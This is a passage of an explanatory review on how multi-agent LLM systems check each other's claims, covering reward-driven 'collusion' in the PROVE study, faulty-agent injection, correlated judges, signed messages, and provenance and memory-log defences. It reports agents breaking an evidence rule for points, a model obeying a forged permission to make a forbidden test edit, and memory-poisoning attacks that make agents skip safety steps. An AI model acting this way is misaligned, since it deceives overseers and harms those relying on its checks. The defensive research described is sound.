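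Across ten models, 93.6% of these interactions included at least one episode in which both agents accepted each other's work without the log, though never the first episode. More capable models weren't more likely to obey the evidence requirement. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues later used for testing, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks, but its agents accepted each other's work without the log in 82% of episodes. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest rate, at 14%.

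The drift comes from the scoring, which gives an agent 10 points when its verdict on the peer's work is correct, whether or not it has seen evidence. If the peer is right with probability p, accepting unseen work earns 10 × p points on average, and rejecting it earns 10 × (1 − p). Luo and colleagues' untrained model solves about 87% of its tasks, so accepting earns 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3. An agent that follows the rule by rejecting unseen work for ten episodes therefore gives up about 74 points. The prompt tells agents to maximise their reward while complying with the rule, but they earn more in each episode, on average, by breaking it.

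One agent whose rejections kept turning out wrong wrote in its private notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing." Of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6-27B, 98 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted a claim without the log. Agents that were still rejecting such claims switched to accepting in the next episode 63.8% of the time after a note relaxing the rule, and 11.4% of the time after other notes.

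Researchers call this behaviour collusion, but it doesn't require any intent to deceive. If an agent knows only that its peer succeeds 87% of the time, it is right to believe the work is probably correct. A reviewer that accepts everything still harms whoever relies on the review, because its approval adds no information beyond the worker's track record, and the faulty 13% passes as if it had been checked.

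A designer might try to fix this with a penalty for approving faulty work. Suppose accepting earns +1 if the work is correct and −(1 + λ) if it is faulty, where λ is the extra penalty for harm. Rejecting earns −1 if the work is correct and +1 if it is faulty. The average rewards are then

accept unseen: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: 1 − 2p

Rejecting scores higher only when λ is greater than (4p − 2) / (1 − p). The table shows how this threshold rises with p, alongside the points in the original game.

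| Peer is right | Points for accepting unseen | Points for rejecting | λ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 87% | 8.7 | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 36 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 196 |

As peers improve, faulty work becomes rarer, so the penalty for accepting it must be larger to outweigh the many times accepting was correct. The designer would also have to know p, which differs between tasks and changes during training. With a very large λ, a few rare failures would dominate what the model learns.

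### Rewarding the evidence

PROVE removes p from the calculation by rewarding each verdict according to the evidence behind it. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a reward.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Full log arrived, work is correct | +1 | −1 |
| Full log arrived, work is faulty | −1 | +1 |
| Full log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

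Without the log, rejecting is always better, however good the peer is. But an agent that rejects everything scores at best 0 when the log is missing, and it loses points by rejecting correct work when the log is there. The agents still see the misleading game points during training, so they must learn to follow the rule despite them.

The reward also has to reach the right outputs. One interaction contains hundreds of model calls and only two verdicts per episode. If every call shared a single total score, an agent that broke the rule once in an otherwise obedient run would get credit for the violation too. PROVE therefore gives each call the reward for the outcome it affects:

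- A verdict gets its own reward from the table.
- A message gets the average reward of both agents' verdicts, because it affects what each of them can check.
- A private note gets the reward for the same agent's next verdict.
- A call made while solving the agent's own task gets +1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it isn't.

Training then compares each call with the same call in other runs of the same tasks. The credit for task solving mattered because the same weights do the work and the reviewing. Partway through training, a version without this credit solved 80.8% of its tasks, compared with 86.7% for the full method.

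Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each, some of which allowed the agents to send the log. They tested it on ten new task sequences with the original ten episodes. The counts of faulty and correct work in the table follow from the percentages they report.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Log too long to send** | | |
| Episodes in which both agents accept without it | 65.0% | 1.0% |
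| Faulty work accepted | 21 of 26 | 1 of 26 |
| Correct work rejected | 50 of 174 | 164 of 174 |
| **Log can be sent** | | |
| Verdicts that accept correct work with the log | 40.5% | 50.5% |
| Verdicts that accept without the log | 47.5% | 33.0% |
| Faulty work accepted | 18 of 26 | 15 of 28 |
| **Both settings** | | |
| Tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The trained agents follow the rule almost perfectly when the log can't arrive, even in episodes seven to ten, which are beyond the length they trained on. They accepted 20 fewer pieces of faulty work than the untrained agents but rejected 114 more pieces of correct work. Judged on those verdicts alone, the change is worthwhile only if approving a piece of faulty work is at least 5.7 times as bad as rejecting a piece of correct work. The change looks better if rejected work goes to someone who can see the log, but if nobody can see it, the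 rule stops the collaboration.

When the log can be sent, the gains are smaller and less certain. The rise from 40.5% to 50.5% has a 95% interval of 0 to 21.5 points, so there may have been almost no gain. The trained agents also approved 15 of 28 faulty pieces of work, hardly better than before. Some of those approvals may have come without the log. But once a complete log arrived, the agents accepted the work 92% of the time both before and after training, so an agent can follow the evidence rule and still misread the evidence.

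Luo and colleagues detected no loss of task success, although the interval of −5.2 to +4.0 points leaves room for a moderate one.

Training mostly changed how agents responded to being marked wrong. After a rejection that cost it points, the untrained model wrote a note relaxing the rule 78% of the time, compared with 32% for the trained model. The untrained model acted on such a note in the next episode 72% of the time, compared with 9% for the trained model. The only episode of mutual acceptance after training began with one of these notes, in which an agent that had rejected seven times in a row decided to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine". It did so, but both agents rejected again in the next episode.

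The trained agent also remained careful when paired with an untrained partner. It accepted claims without seeing the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position. Its partner still did so 69.0% of the time, so working with a careful reviewer did not make the partner careful. The trained agent's behaviour persisted when the rule was reworded and when messages were limited to 100 or 400 characters.

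Luo and colleagues avoid simpler remedies because these change the setting rather than the model. Shi and colleagues found that giving agents less of their shared history reduces unsupported acceptance, but agents need that memory for long tasks. Removing the points that encourage acceptance may come too late, because Cahyono (2026) found that agents that had learned to accept unverified work kept doing so after the incentive was gone and they had a new partner.

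### What counts as having seen the evidence

All of PROVE's results come from one game and one model with 27 billion parameters. Its test for evidence is also simple. The researchers' software removes the spaces from the real log, cuts it into 50-character pieces and checks that at least 99% of them appear word for word in the peer's messages. This suits rules such as approving code only after the tests pass, but not rules that require judging whether the evidence is good enough, such as a prompt that asks for a specific reason.

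The check is sometimes too strict even for a log. When the log could be sent, 36.4% of the trained model's apparent violations followed a complete log with slightly different formatting. With a check that compares only letters and digits, acceptance without the log still fell from 35.0% to 21.0%, though many violations remain.

The software can compare a message with the real log, but the reviewing agent has no copy of the log and no other way within the game to tell whether the text is genuine. This matters because agents in the Hugging Face attack faked tool calls in their own transcripts, as Luo and colleagues note. Luo and colleagues suggest that deployed systems take their evidence from a channel outside the agents' reach, such as signed tool outputs or append-only logs.

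Agents may follow an evidence rule more easily when they can get the evidence themselves. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave teams of three agents a shared copy of a program and a message board. The teams ran on GPT-5.6 Sol alone or on a mix of Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each program had a real bug and a test that no correct repair could pass, and the agents weren't allowed to edit the test. They could read the code and run the tests, and they usually rechecked a peer's claim before acting on it. The samples were small, and because Zhang didn't plant any false claims, the study doesn't measure how many errors this checking would catch.

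The habit didn't extend to claims of permission. When Zhang gave single agents a forged message saying that someone had authorised the forbidden edit, Sol made the edit in 2 of the 7 runs where it had a full set of editing tools. Fable never did, reasoning that a message from that source couldn't override the standing rule. An agent can check whether a bug is real by rerunning a test, but to check a permission it has to find out who gave it.

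## How much does a check by another agent add?

An agent often lacks the evidence, tools or time to check a peer's claim, so a system can have another agent check it. In some tests this undid nearly all the damage from a faulty agent, but in others it added nothing or did harm. Checks helped most when the checker could go back to the original problem or run the work, and least when it was the same model reading the same text.

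### Three ways to check

Suppose the coding agent has rewritten the function that computes due dates. The system can check it in three ways:

- A second agent writes the function from the same specification without seeing the first version, and the system compares the two.
- A reviewer reads the first agent's code and looks for mistakes.
- An inspector reads every message that passes between the agents and corrects errors before they travel further.

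The blind second agent gives the most independent evidence, since the first answer can't influence it. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) notes that showing a checker the first answer can focus the check but can also anchor the checker's judgement. To separate the two effects, the study compares a checker with a second agent that attempts the task again. Without that control, an experimenter could credit checking with a gain that came from a second attempt. Isolated self-correction beat debate among ten copies largely because the copies couldn't influence one another.

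A checker can reuse the answer it is meant to test. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026), one model turned a clinical trial's criteria into a formal rule. A second model read the same text and wrote a program, and software then tried to prove that the program always matched the rule. Some programs from a weaker second model passed because they just called the first model's rule, so the software was comparing the rule with itself. Removing these cases lowered the agreement rate from 14.3% to 13.2%.

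When two blind attempts disagree, the mismatch shows that something needs a closer look, but not which version is wrong. Such mismatches can be common. When Maji had one model independently formalise the same text twice, the results agreed only 59.3% of the time.

### Faulty agents and the Inspector

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much damage one bad agent does and how much of that damage checking repairs. They first posted the study in 2024 and ran their agents on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

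The experiments made an agent faulty in one of two ways. AutoTransform uses a language model to rewrite the agent's profile, the text that describes its job, so that the agent keeps doing its job but introduces errors that are hard to notice. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and corrupts its messages. By default, it replaces a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message with wrong ones. The other agents were not warned.

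The researchers tested six existing systems on programming, trick arithmetic, translation and judging texts. One faulty agent lowered the average score by 23.7 points in linear systems, where work passes one way down a chain. The drop was 10.5 points in flat systems, where all the agents talk to each other, and 5.5 points in hierarchical systems, where an agent such as a judge sits above others that discuss the task. Huang and colleagues think the agent at the top helps because it sees several versions of an answer. They tested only two systems of each structure, so other differences between the systems may have contributed to these results. The paper's conclusion also gives larger drops for the hierarchical structure (12.1% and 9.2%), but the three structures ranked in the same order for both models and both kinds of fault.

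They then tried two remedies. The Challenger is text added to every agent's profile that lets the agent dispute what others send instead of just doing its own part. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts all messages to check and correct them. The table gives the percentage of programming problems solved by Self-collaboration, a linear system with an analyst, a coder and a tester.

| Remedy | No faulty agent | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
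|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

AutoTransform lowered this system's score by 32.9 points, and the two remedies together recovered 31.7 of them, or 96.4%. They recovered 93% of the loss caused by AutoInject, and they did not lower the score when no agent was faulty. The Challenger resembles the skeptical instructions that mostly replaced one kind of error with another in Hussain and Nielbo's tests. It probably did better here because the agents could read the code they were disputing, whereas Hussain and Nielbo's models saw only answers.

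However, agents that read the code could still accept bugs. In one example, agents spotted a bug when the code had no comments but accepted it when the code included a false comment that the bug was fixed. This kind of comment could mislead all six systems.

### What an inspector has to see

Huang and colleagues' Inspector received the conversation history, so it could see the task. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an inspector depends on seeing the task, by comparing inspectors that could see the original problem with inspectors that couldn't.

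Researchers split 120 GSM-Hard arithmetic problems into four stages: extract the facts, set up the calculation, compute, and format the answer. Each later stage received only the previous stage's output. They planted a false step and a wrong answer in the first stage's output, then added an inspector. On four small open-weight models, accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher when the inspector could see the original problem.

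On two of the models, the inspector that wasn't shown the problem didn't change any results, because it had nothing to compare the faulty message with. When the researchers ran it on pipelines with no fault, it lowered accuracy by 19.2 points with Phi-4 and 13.3 points with Llama 3.1 8B.

An inspector that can see the original problem can solve it again, and this may be most of what it contributes. On three of the four models, one direct call to the model beat the intact four-stage pipeline by 12.5 to 31.7 points, and on the fourth the difference was not significant. Bu and colleagues therefore describe the repair that adds the fewest tokens, which shows the original problem to a later stage, as "the single call in disguise". Showing the problem to the stage right after the fault raised the share of fault-free accuracy that Qwen3-14B kept from 37% to 76%, and added about 60 tokens to the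 original 918. Giving a stage the full record of earlier outputs didn't help, because the record contained the fault.

Bu and colleagues describe the inspector comparison as exploratory, and they switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. A larger model that reasons might notice more planted errors without the problem, or make the pipeline unnecessary.

Tests on broader tasks also favour central checking. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared team structures in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on tasks such as web research and software engineering. Teams whose agents worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator that validated the work before combining it. The coordinator also divided up the work, so checking may not explain the whole difference. On a planning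 task with interdependent steps, every team structure did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

### Counting independent opinions

A system can add more checkers, but their agreement is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. Agents have correlated errors when they tend to be wrong on the same questions in the same way. To measure this, researchers mark every answer as right or wrong and compute the correlation r between two agents' marks. If r is 0, one agent's mistakes tell nothing about the other's. If r is 1, the two are always wrong on the same questions. For n agents with an average correlation of r between pairs,

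effective number of independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

Averaging n independent readings divides the variance, a measure of random error, by n. If every pair of readings has a correlation of r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1) × r. The n readings are therefore equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones, a formula from survey statistics. Five agents with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 5/3, or about 1.7 independent agents.

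| Agents | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/r. At r = 0.5, no number of extra agents gets past two.

Correlated errors also make agreement between just two agents weaker evidence. Suppose each agent is right 80% of the time on two-option questions. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.5, they are both right on 72% of questions and both wrong on 12%, so an answer they agree on is right only 86% of the time. The second agent's agreement then raises confidence by 6 points, compared with 14 if their errors were independent.

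Measured correlations are high, and higher among the best models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. The table covers 400 response pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for such judgements.

| Panel | Average judge's accuracy | r | Effective number | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
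| Ten judges from five small open-weight models | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using three of them instead of one gained about a point. Across the six frontier judges, models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as the Gemini models were with each other (0.40), whereas the correlation between a frontier model and a small one was 0.07.

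A panel with a high effective number can still be inaccurate, as the top row shows, because the number measures how much the judges' errors overlap, and weak judges can be wrong in different ways. On RewardBench, the three frontier models from different companies had the lowest effective number and the best accuracy. On a set of safety judgements where these models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

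Even unanimous agreement among models is weaker evidence than it would be if they judged independently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine models gave the same label to 319 of 1,000 texts, and 90.9% of those labels were right. If nine equally accurate judges had worked independently, 99.99% of their unanimous labels would have been right.

### Three roles for one model

A designer with only one model may try to create variety by giving its copies different roles. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested this with three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat that had to decide whether a passage of evidence supports a claim. The skeptic looked for contradictions and missing support, the advocate accepted paraphrase and direct inference, and the domain expert checked that the evidence covered every name, quantity and part of the claim.

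Each copy first worked alone, giving a verdict, a confidence and its reasons. It then read the others' arguments and could change its verdict. This took six model calls per claim. Under a fixed rule, any two matching verdicts decided the outcome. The skeptic could veto a vote only if no two agents had agreed.

Ji compared the panel with a single judge on 1,950 examples from six datasets and ran the panel in every speaking order. The evidence supported half of the examples. The table gives accuracy in percent.

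| Dataset | Single judge | Panel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC (Wikipedia facts with subtle edits) | 76.8 | 85.3 | +8.5 |
| Composed (four claims that must all hold) | 48.5 | 50.5 | +2.0 |
| RAGTruth (answers written from retrieved text) | 63.8 | 65.8 | +2.0 |
| HaluEval (invented answers to questions) | 82.4 | 82.9 | +0.5 |
| WiCE (detailed Wikipedia claims) | 82.8 | 80.9 | −2.0 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 81.3 | 76.9 | −4.4 |

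Only the differences on VitaminC, Composed and SciFact were statistically reliable, and on Composed both systems did about as well as guessing. The single judge was GPT-5 mini, a weaker model than the panel's, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of debate. Despite its better model and six times as many calls, the panel did worse than the single judge on SciFact. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single judge on three of the datasets, the panel scored 1.3 to 2.3 points lower on all three. Those differences don't match the panel's scores in the main comparison, so they probably come from separate runs.

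Where the panel's results changed, it was mostly because the panel had become either more likely or less likely to accept claims. On VitaminC, it recognised 76.4% of the supported claims, up from 58.4%, but did slightly worse on the unsupported ones. On RAGTruth, it caught 10.7 points more of the unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 6.7 points more of the supported ones. Skeptical instructions produce the same tradeoff, and it helps only where the single judge erred too far in the opposite direction. The second round added little that was new. Ji measured how much each second-round argument differed in meaning from what the agents had already written, and the typical difference was very small.

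The agents' stated confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right. It had a correlation of 0.10 with correctness and 0.69 with the confidence the same agent had stated before the discussion. A right verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one 60.6% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Verdicts given at 60% to 70% confidence were right 62.9% of the time, but those given at 90% or more were right only about 58% of the time.

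The three roles also often made the same mistakes. The correlation was 0.86 between the advocate and the expert, 0.65 between the skeptic and the expert, and 0.52 between the skeptic and the advocate. The average is 0.67, so by the formula the panel is equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges. The skeptic added the most useful variety, but the advocate and the expert could outvote it before its veto applied.

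Ji then tried to improve the role descriptions automatically. The best rewrite raised accuracy on 120 fresh examples from 53.3% to 59.2%, and a second test found a similar gain. But the first result could be luck because Ji tested seven alternatives, and the original panel had abstained on all seven examples that the best rewrite fixed. The panel got the same 49 examples wrong with every version of the descriptions.

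### What makes a check independent

The simplest change is to have the same model review the work without the conversation that produced it. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A fresh session scored 28.6%, a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. The difference between the fresh session and the single review wasn't significant. Song had first reported a clear advantage for the fresh session over the single review, but withdrew the claim after finding one run whose records nobody could verify. On average, each type of review found less than 30% of the errors.

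Repeating the review mostly adds false alarms. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a further round raised the number of reported errors from 9.3 to 15.2 per item, but the number of real ones only from 2.64 to 3.03.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models check one another's answers on nine benchmarks and measured how much more often an accepted answer is right than an unchecked one. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time and its checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If the checker instead accepts 60% of wrong answers, the gain falls to 9 points.

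Models gained least from checking themselves and most from a checker in another model family. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the ones it was judging, the more wrong answers it accepted. Checking also helped more in mathematics and logic puzzles than in factual recall, where a checker needs the same knowledge as the agent that answered. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that coming from different companies is a poor guide to whether two leading models differ. To find out, a designer has to measure the errors the models share on questions with known answers.

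The inspector experiments give the clearest evidence that different sources help a checker, since access to the original problem made almost all the difference. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues for a design that takes this further, in which one checker gets a draft and its sources and looks for unsupported claims, while another judges the argument without access to the sources. Ji also suggests giving agents different evidence, but did not test this.

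**Running the work.** *Grading the Graders* (2026) classes another model's answer as "external but not independent" because it comes from the same error-prone process, unlike the result of running a program. Huang and colleagues' study offers indirect evidence that this difference matters. Injected syntax errors had minimal effect on Self-collaboration, which uses a compiler, software that rejects code it can't parse. A compiler accepts a wrong loop boundary, so catching that error takes a test. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) points out that a checker can run tests without understanding the code. But if the same agent wrote the code and the tests, both may contain the same misreading of the leap-year rule.

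### Added calls and delay

| Check | Extra model calls | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Blind second agent | One more full attempt | Little, if both work at once |
| Fresh reviewer | One session | The length of the review |
| Inspector | One for each message | Added to every message |
| Ji's panel | Six calls in place of one | Not consistently recorded |
| Fetching a cited page again or rerunning a calculation | Usually none | 0.2 to 0.5 seconds |

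The last delay comes from *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), which uses such checks when a system has no record of an agent's own tool calls. Reviews by a model take much longer. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026), a five-stage review of a design document took about 9 minutes, compared with 1.8 minutes for a single directed reviewer. The five-stage review found 44.9% of the planted defects, while one fresh review found 50.4%.

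## What does a signed message prove?

A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the sender was allowed to make the request or that the message is true. Newer designs therefore attach records from someone other than the sender, showing who gave permission and what happened. In one benchmark, built by the designer of the protocol it tests, such records stopped 702 of 712 false messages, while models of deployed protocols that authenticate only the sender stopped at most 30.

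A digital signature uses two linked keys. The sender keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software uses the private key and the text of a message to compute a short code, the signature, which only a holder of the private key can produce. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. If someone changes $120 to $920 in a signed message, the check fails.

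In the billing example, a signature shows the coding agent that the report of a failed leap-year test came from the testing agent. The coding agent needs this because a trust weight is useless if any program can write in a trusted agent's name. But the signature doesn't show that the report is correct, since a testing agent that misread the log can still validly sign its mistaken report.

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) uses a refund example to show what else a receiver needs to know. A customer-service agent asks a payments agent to refund $120 on order 81. It adds that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for this order, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from the company's server. The payments agent faces three separate questions.

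| Question | In the refund example | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent this? | Did the customer-service agent write the message? | A signature |
| Was the sender entitled to ask? | Did Alice allow a refund of this size? | A record of the permission that leads back to Alice |
| Is the content true? | Did the tests pass? | A record from whoever ran them |

### Signed cards and signed requests

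Most signatures that agents use today prove only who the signer is. Agent2Agent (A2A), a Google protocol, lets agents from different makers find and message one another. It reached version 1.0 in March 2026 (specification.website, *a2a agent cards*). Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its web address, skills and login requirements. *Card signing*, a documentation page from the agent-building framework AG2, explains that anyone who can alter a card can send its readers to a different computer or remove a login requirement. A signature exposes the change, even after the card has passed through a registry.

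*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* reports that, under the 1.0 specification, a publisher can choose whether to sign its agent card, and a client should verify any signature it finds. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the client first rewrites the card in a standard form, so that spacing and field order don't matter, and then fetches the public key from a key set that the signature points to. An impostor could supply a fake card with a valid signature and a link to its own key, so the check helps only a client that has already decided which signers to trust.

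The card's signature also doesn't cover the agent's messages, which A2A 1.0 leaves unsigned, as Ghosh points out. Some other protocols sign each web request using the RFC 9421 standard, so the receiver knows who sent it. The designers of ANP, one of these protocols, warn that authenticating a sender doesn't give it business authority.

None of this helps when the sender itself is unreliable. Ghosh points out that a lying agent can sign its lies with its own key. The customer-service agent may also have read an email with planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection, or reported a failed tool call as a success.

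### Signed and false

Models can also treat a signature as evidence that a claim is true. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, had an agent choose between two software packages using descriptions written by their publishers. One description contained a false sentence about the rival package, for instance that its makers had stopped developing it. The agent chose the dishonest publisher's package in all 72 trials without a signature and in 69 of 72 with a valid one. In 36 of the 72 signed trials, it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim, though the signature showed only who had published the package. Across eight models, the attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100%.

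The attack still worked in all 72 trials when each description was labelled as its publisher's own statement. The agent repeated the label and then reasoned from the claim anyway.

Louck and colleagues propose checking a speaker's standing, meaning whether it is entitled to make claims about a given subject. A publisher may describe its own package but has no standing to announce that a rival's package is finished. A model has to work out from the text whom a claim is about, but the rest of the check is a lookup that doesn't require knowing whether the claim is true. The check flagged 0.9% of 645 honest pairs of entries. A system that edited only the flagged entries stopped 130 of 131 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and changed none of 348 honest choices. On 13 further models, removing the flagged sentences cut the attack's success rate from 50.7% to 10.3%.

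A publisher can still lie about its own package. The rule also needs exceptions when agents work as a team, since a testing agent's job is to make claims about another agent's code. Louck and colleagues allow for this by letting the system's operator specify who may make each kind of claim.

### Tracing an instruction back to a person

Agents often receive instructions that have passed through several other agents. In *HDP* (Human Delegation Provenance), Dalugoda (2026) proposes a token, a small signed file that travels with the task and shows which person authorised it.

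1. Alice authorises a task. The issuing software writes down who she is, what she allowed (in ordinary language), which session this is and when the permission expires, by default after 24 hours. It can also list the tools the agents may use and how many times they may pass the task on. It signs all of this.
2. Each agent that passes the task on adds an entry with its name, the time and a summary of what it is doing. The signature on an entry covers Alice's authorisation and every earlier entry, so if someone edits or removes one, its signature and all the later ones fail.
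3. The receiver checks the version, the expiry time, the signature on the authorisation, the numbering of the entries, the signature on each entry, the length of the chain and the session. It needs only the issuer's public key, the session's identifier and a clock.

A payments agent could then refuse a refund instruction that arrives with no token or with one copied from an earlier session. Dalugoda reports that checking a ten-entry chain takes under 2 milliseconds, but reports no test of the protocol against attacks.

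He acknowledges that HDP records what Alice allowed but doesn't enforce it, so some other program has to decide whether a $120 refund fits her words. HDP also doesn't fully prevent prompt injection. A planted instruction could lead a legitimate agent to add a genuine entry with a misleading summary, and every check would pass.

The current version signs every entry with the issuer's single key, so a signature doesn't show that the agent named in an entry wrote it. If agents can use that key themselves, a compromised agent could presumably add entries in other agents' names. Dalugoda plans separate keys for the next version.

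Even basic signing is rare among deployed agents. Dalugoda cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, which surveyed 30 systems and found only one that signs its requests cryptographically.

### Messages that carry their evidence

Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), is designed to answer all three questions. It relies on attested records, which are written and signed by a party other than the agent making the claim.

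A separate program called the signer holds all the keys and keeps a log. The agent can't control the signer or write to the log. Every tool call goes first to the signer, which decides whether to allow it and logs the decision. For calls that matter, another program, the executor, runs the call and reports the result directly to the signer.

The log's structure lets a receiver check that a record is in it without seeing the rest of the log. The signer computes a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anything in the record does. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, which it signs. To show that a record belongs to the log, the sender supplies the record and an inclusion proof, which contains the other hashes needed to recompute the final hash. The receiver recomputes that hash and compares it with the signed one. The proof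 needs about 10 hashes for a log of 1,000 records and about 20 for a log of a million.

The refund then goes as follows:

1. The customer-service agent asks for permission to request refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for the next hour. The signer puts this to Alice and logs the question and her answer. When she approves, it issues a signed permission called a grant.
2. The agent writes a request for $120 and attaches the grant and the claim that Alice approved it. The claim comes with three log records and their inclusion proofs: the decision that a person had to be asked, the question put to Alice, and her answer.
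3. The signer signs the message in that agent's name. It refuses if the agent tries to write as somebody else.
4. The payments agent's software checks everything without contacting anyone, including whether the message is new and addressed to it.

The software classifies each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim is proven if attested records show what it states. It is unproven if it has no evidence, if only the agent's own report supports it, or if the software can't determine whether a record matches. It fails if the evidence has been altered, contradicts the claim or is irrelevant to it. A few kinds of claim fail regardless of the evidence, such as one about a test command that always reports success.

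| Message | Result |
|---|---|
| $120 refund with the records of Alice's approval | Accepted |
| The same, plus "the tests passed" with no evidence | Accepted, but with the test claim marked unproven |
| $120 refund with one record's hash altered | Rejected |
| $500 refund under the same grant | Rejected, because the grant stops at $200 |

The receiver should treat an unproven claim as only the sender's word, and assess it using trust weights, stated confidence and the other ways of judging a claim without evidence.

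### Why an agent's own report proves nothing

If an agent runs a test itself and tells the signer that it passed, the signer will log this. The signature then proves only that the agent reported a pass, because the signer has no independent evidence of the result. PCM therefore has the signer mark each record by which party supplied it, so an agent can't get a better mark by writing one into its report. No number of the agent's own reports can prove a claim. This would close a gap in the game that PROVE uses for training, where a reviewer couldn't tell a genuine work log from a forged one.

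Agents can also mislead with genuine records, because they choose the names of their own calls. An agent could label a harmless request to read a file "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, and then claim that she approved "refund-81-approved". An early draft of PCM accepted such claims. The current version looks up what Alice was asked, and the receiver's software can check whether her approval covers the refund being requested.

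### Authority that only narrows

A grant may allow its holder to pass the permission on. If Alice had agreed to that, the customer-service agent could ask the signer to let a second agent request refunds of up to $100 on order 81 for the next half hour. The signer would refuse a limit of $300, a later expiry time, or a grant that left out the order number, even if the new grant was stricter in another way. The receiver checks the whole chain again and tests the request against every grant in it.

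Alice allowed $200, so nobody further down the chain can authorize more than that. She also doesn't have to approve each step, because a narrower grant permits nothing she hasn't already approved. The chain must begin with a person's recorded approval, so a message that merely claims permission, like the forged one that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obeyed in Zhang's experiment, is not enough. One weakness is that nobody can cancel a grant early, so the signer limits the original one to 24 hours.

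### Checking what memory claims

The same idea works for notes that an agent reads back from memory. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) studied an attack in which a hijacked plugin writes notes such as "validation of this source is complete". The agent then believes it has already done a safety step and skips it.

Their defence keeps a second log, which only the trusted code that carries out actions can write to. If the agent tries to skip a step, the system checks this log for an entry showing that the step ran for this particular source or purchase. If there isn't one, it runs the step. Rahman and Kim tested this on three tasks: adding a medical record, answering a question and completing a purchase. The table gives percentages for notes that the attacker reworded to avoid suspicious phrases. A legitimate skip is one where the step really had run.

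| Defence | Attacks that worked, GPT-4o | Attacks that worked, Llama 3.1 8B | Legitimate skips kept, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 44 | 100 |
| Filter for suspicious wording | 99 | 43 | 67 |
| Filter for unusual notes | 85 | 43 | 100 |
| Signed notes | 99 | 44 | 100 |
| Repeat every safety step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Log of executed steps | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Signing had no effect because the plugin had permission to write notes, so its forgeries carried valid signatures. The zeros for the log are less informative than they look because the design almost guarantees them. Ordinary code overrides any skip that the log doesn't support, whatever the model decided. The models are also old, although the stronger one was fooled by the reworded notes more often.

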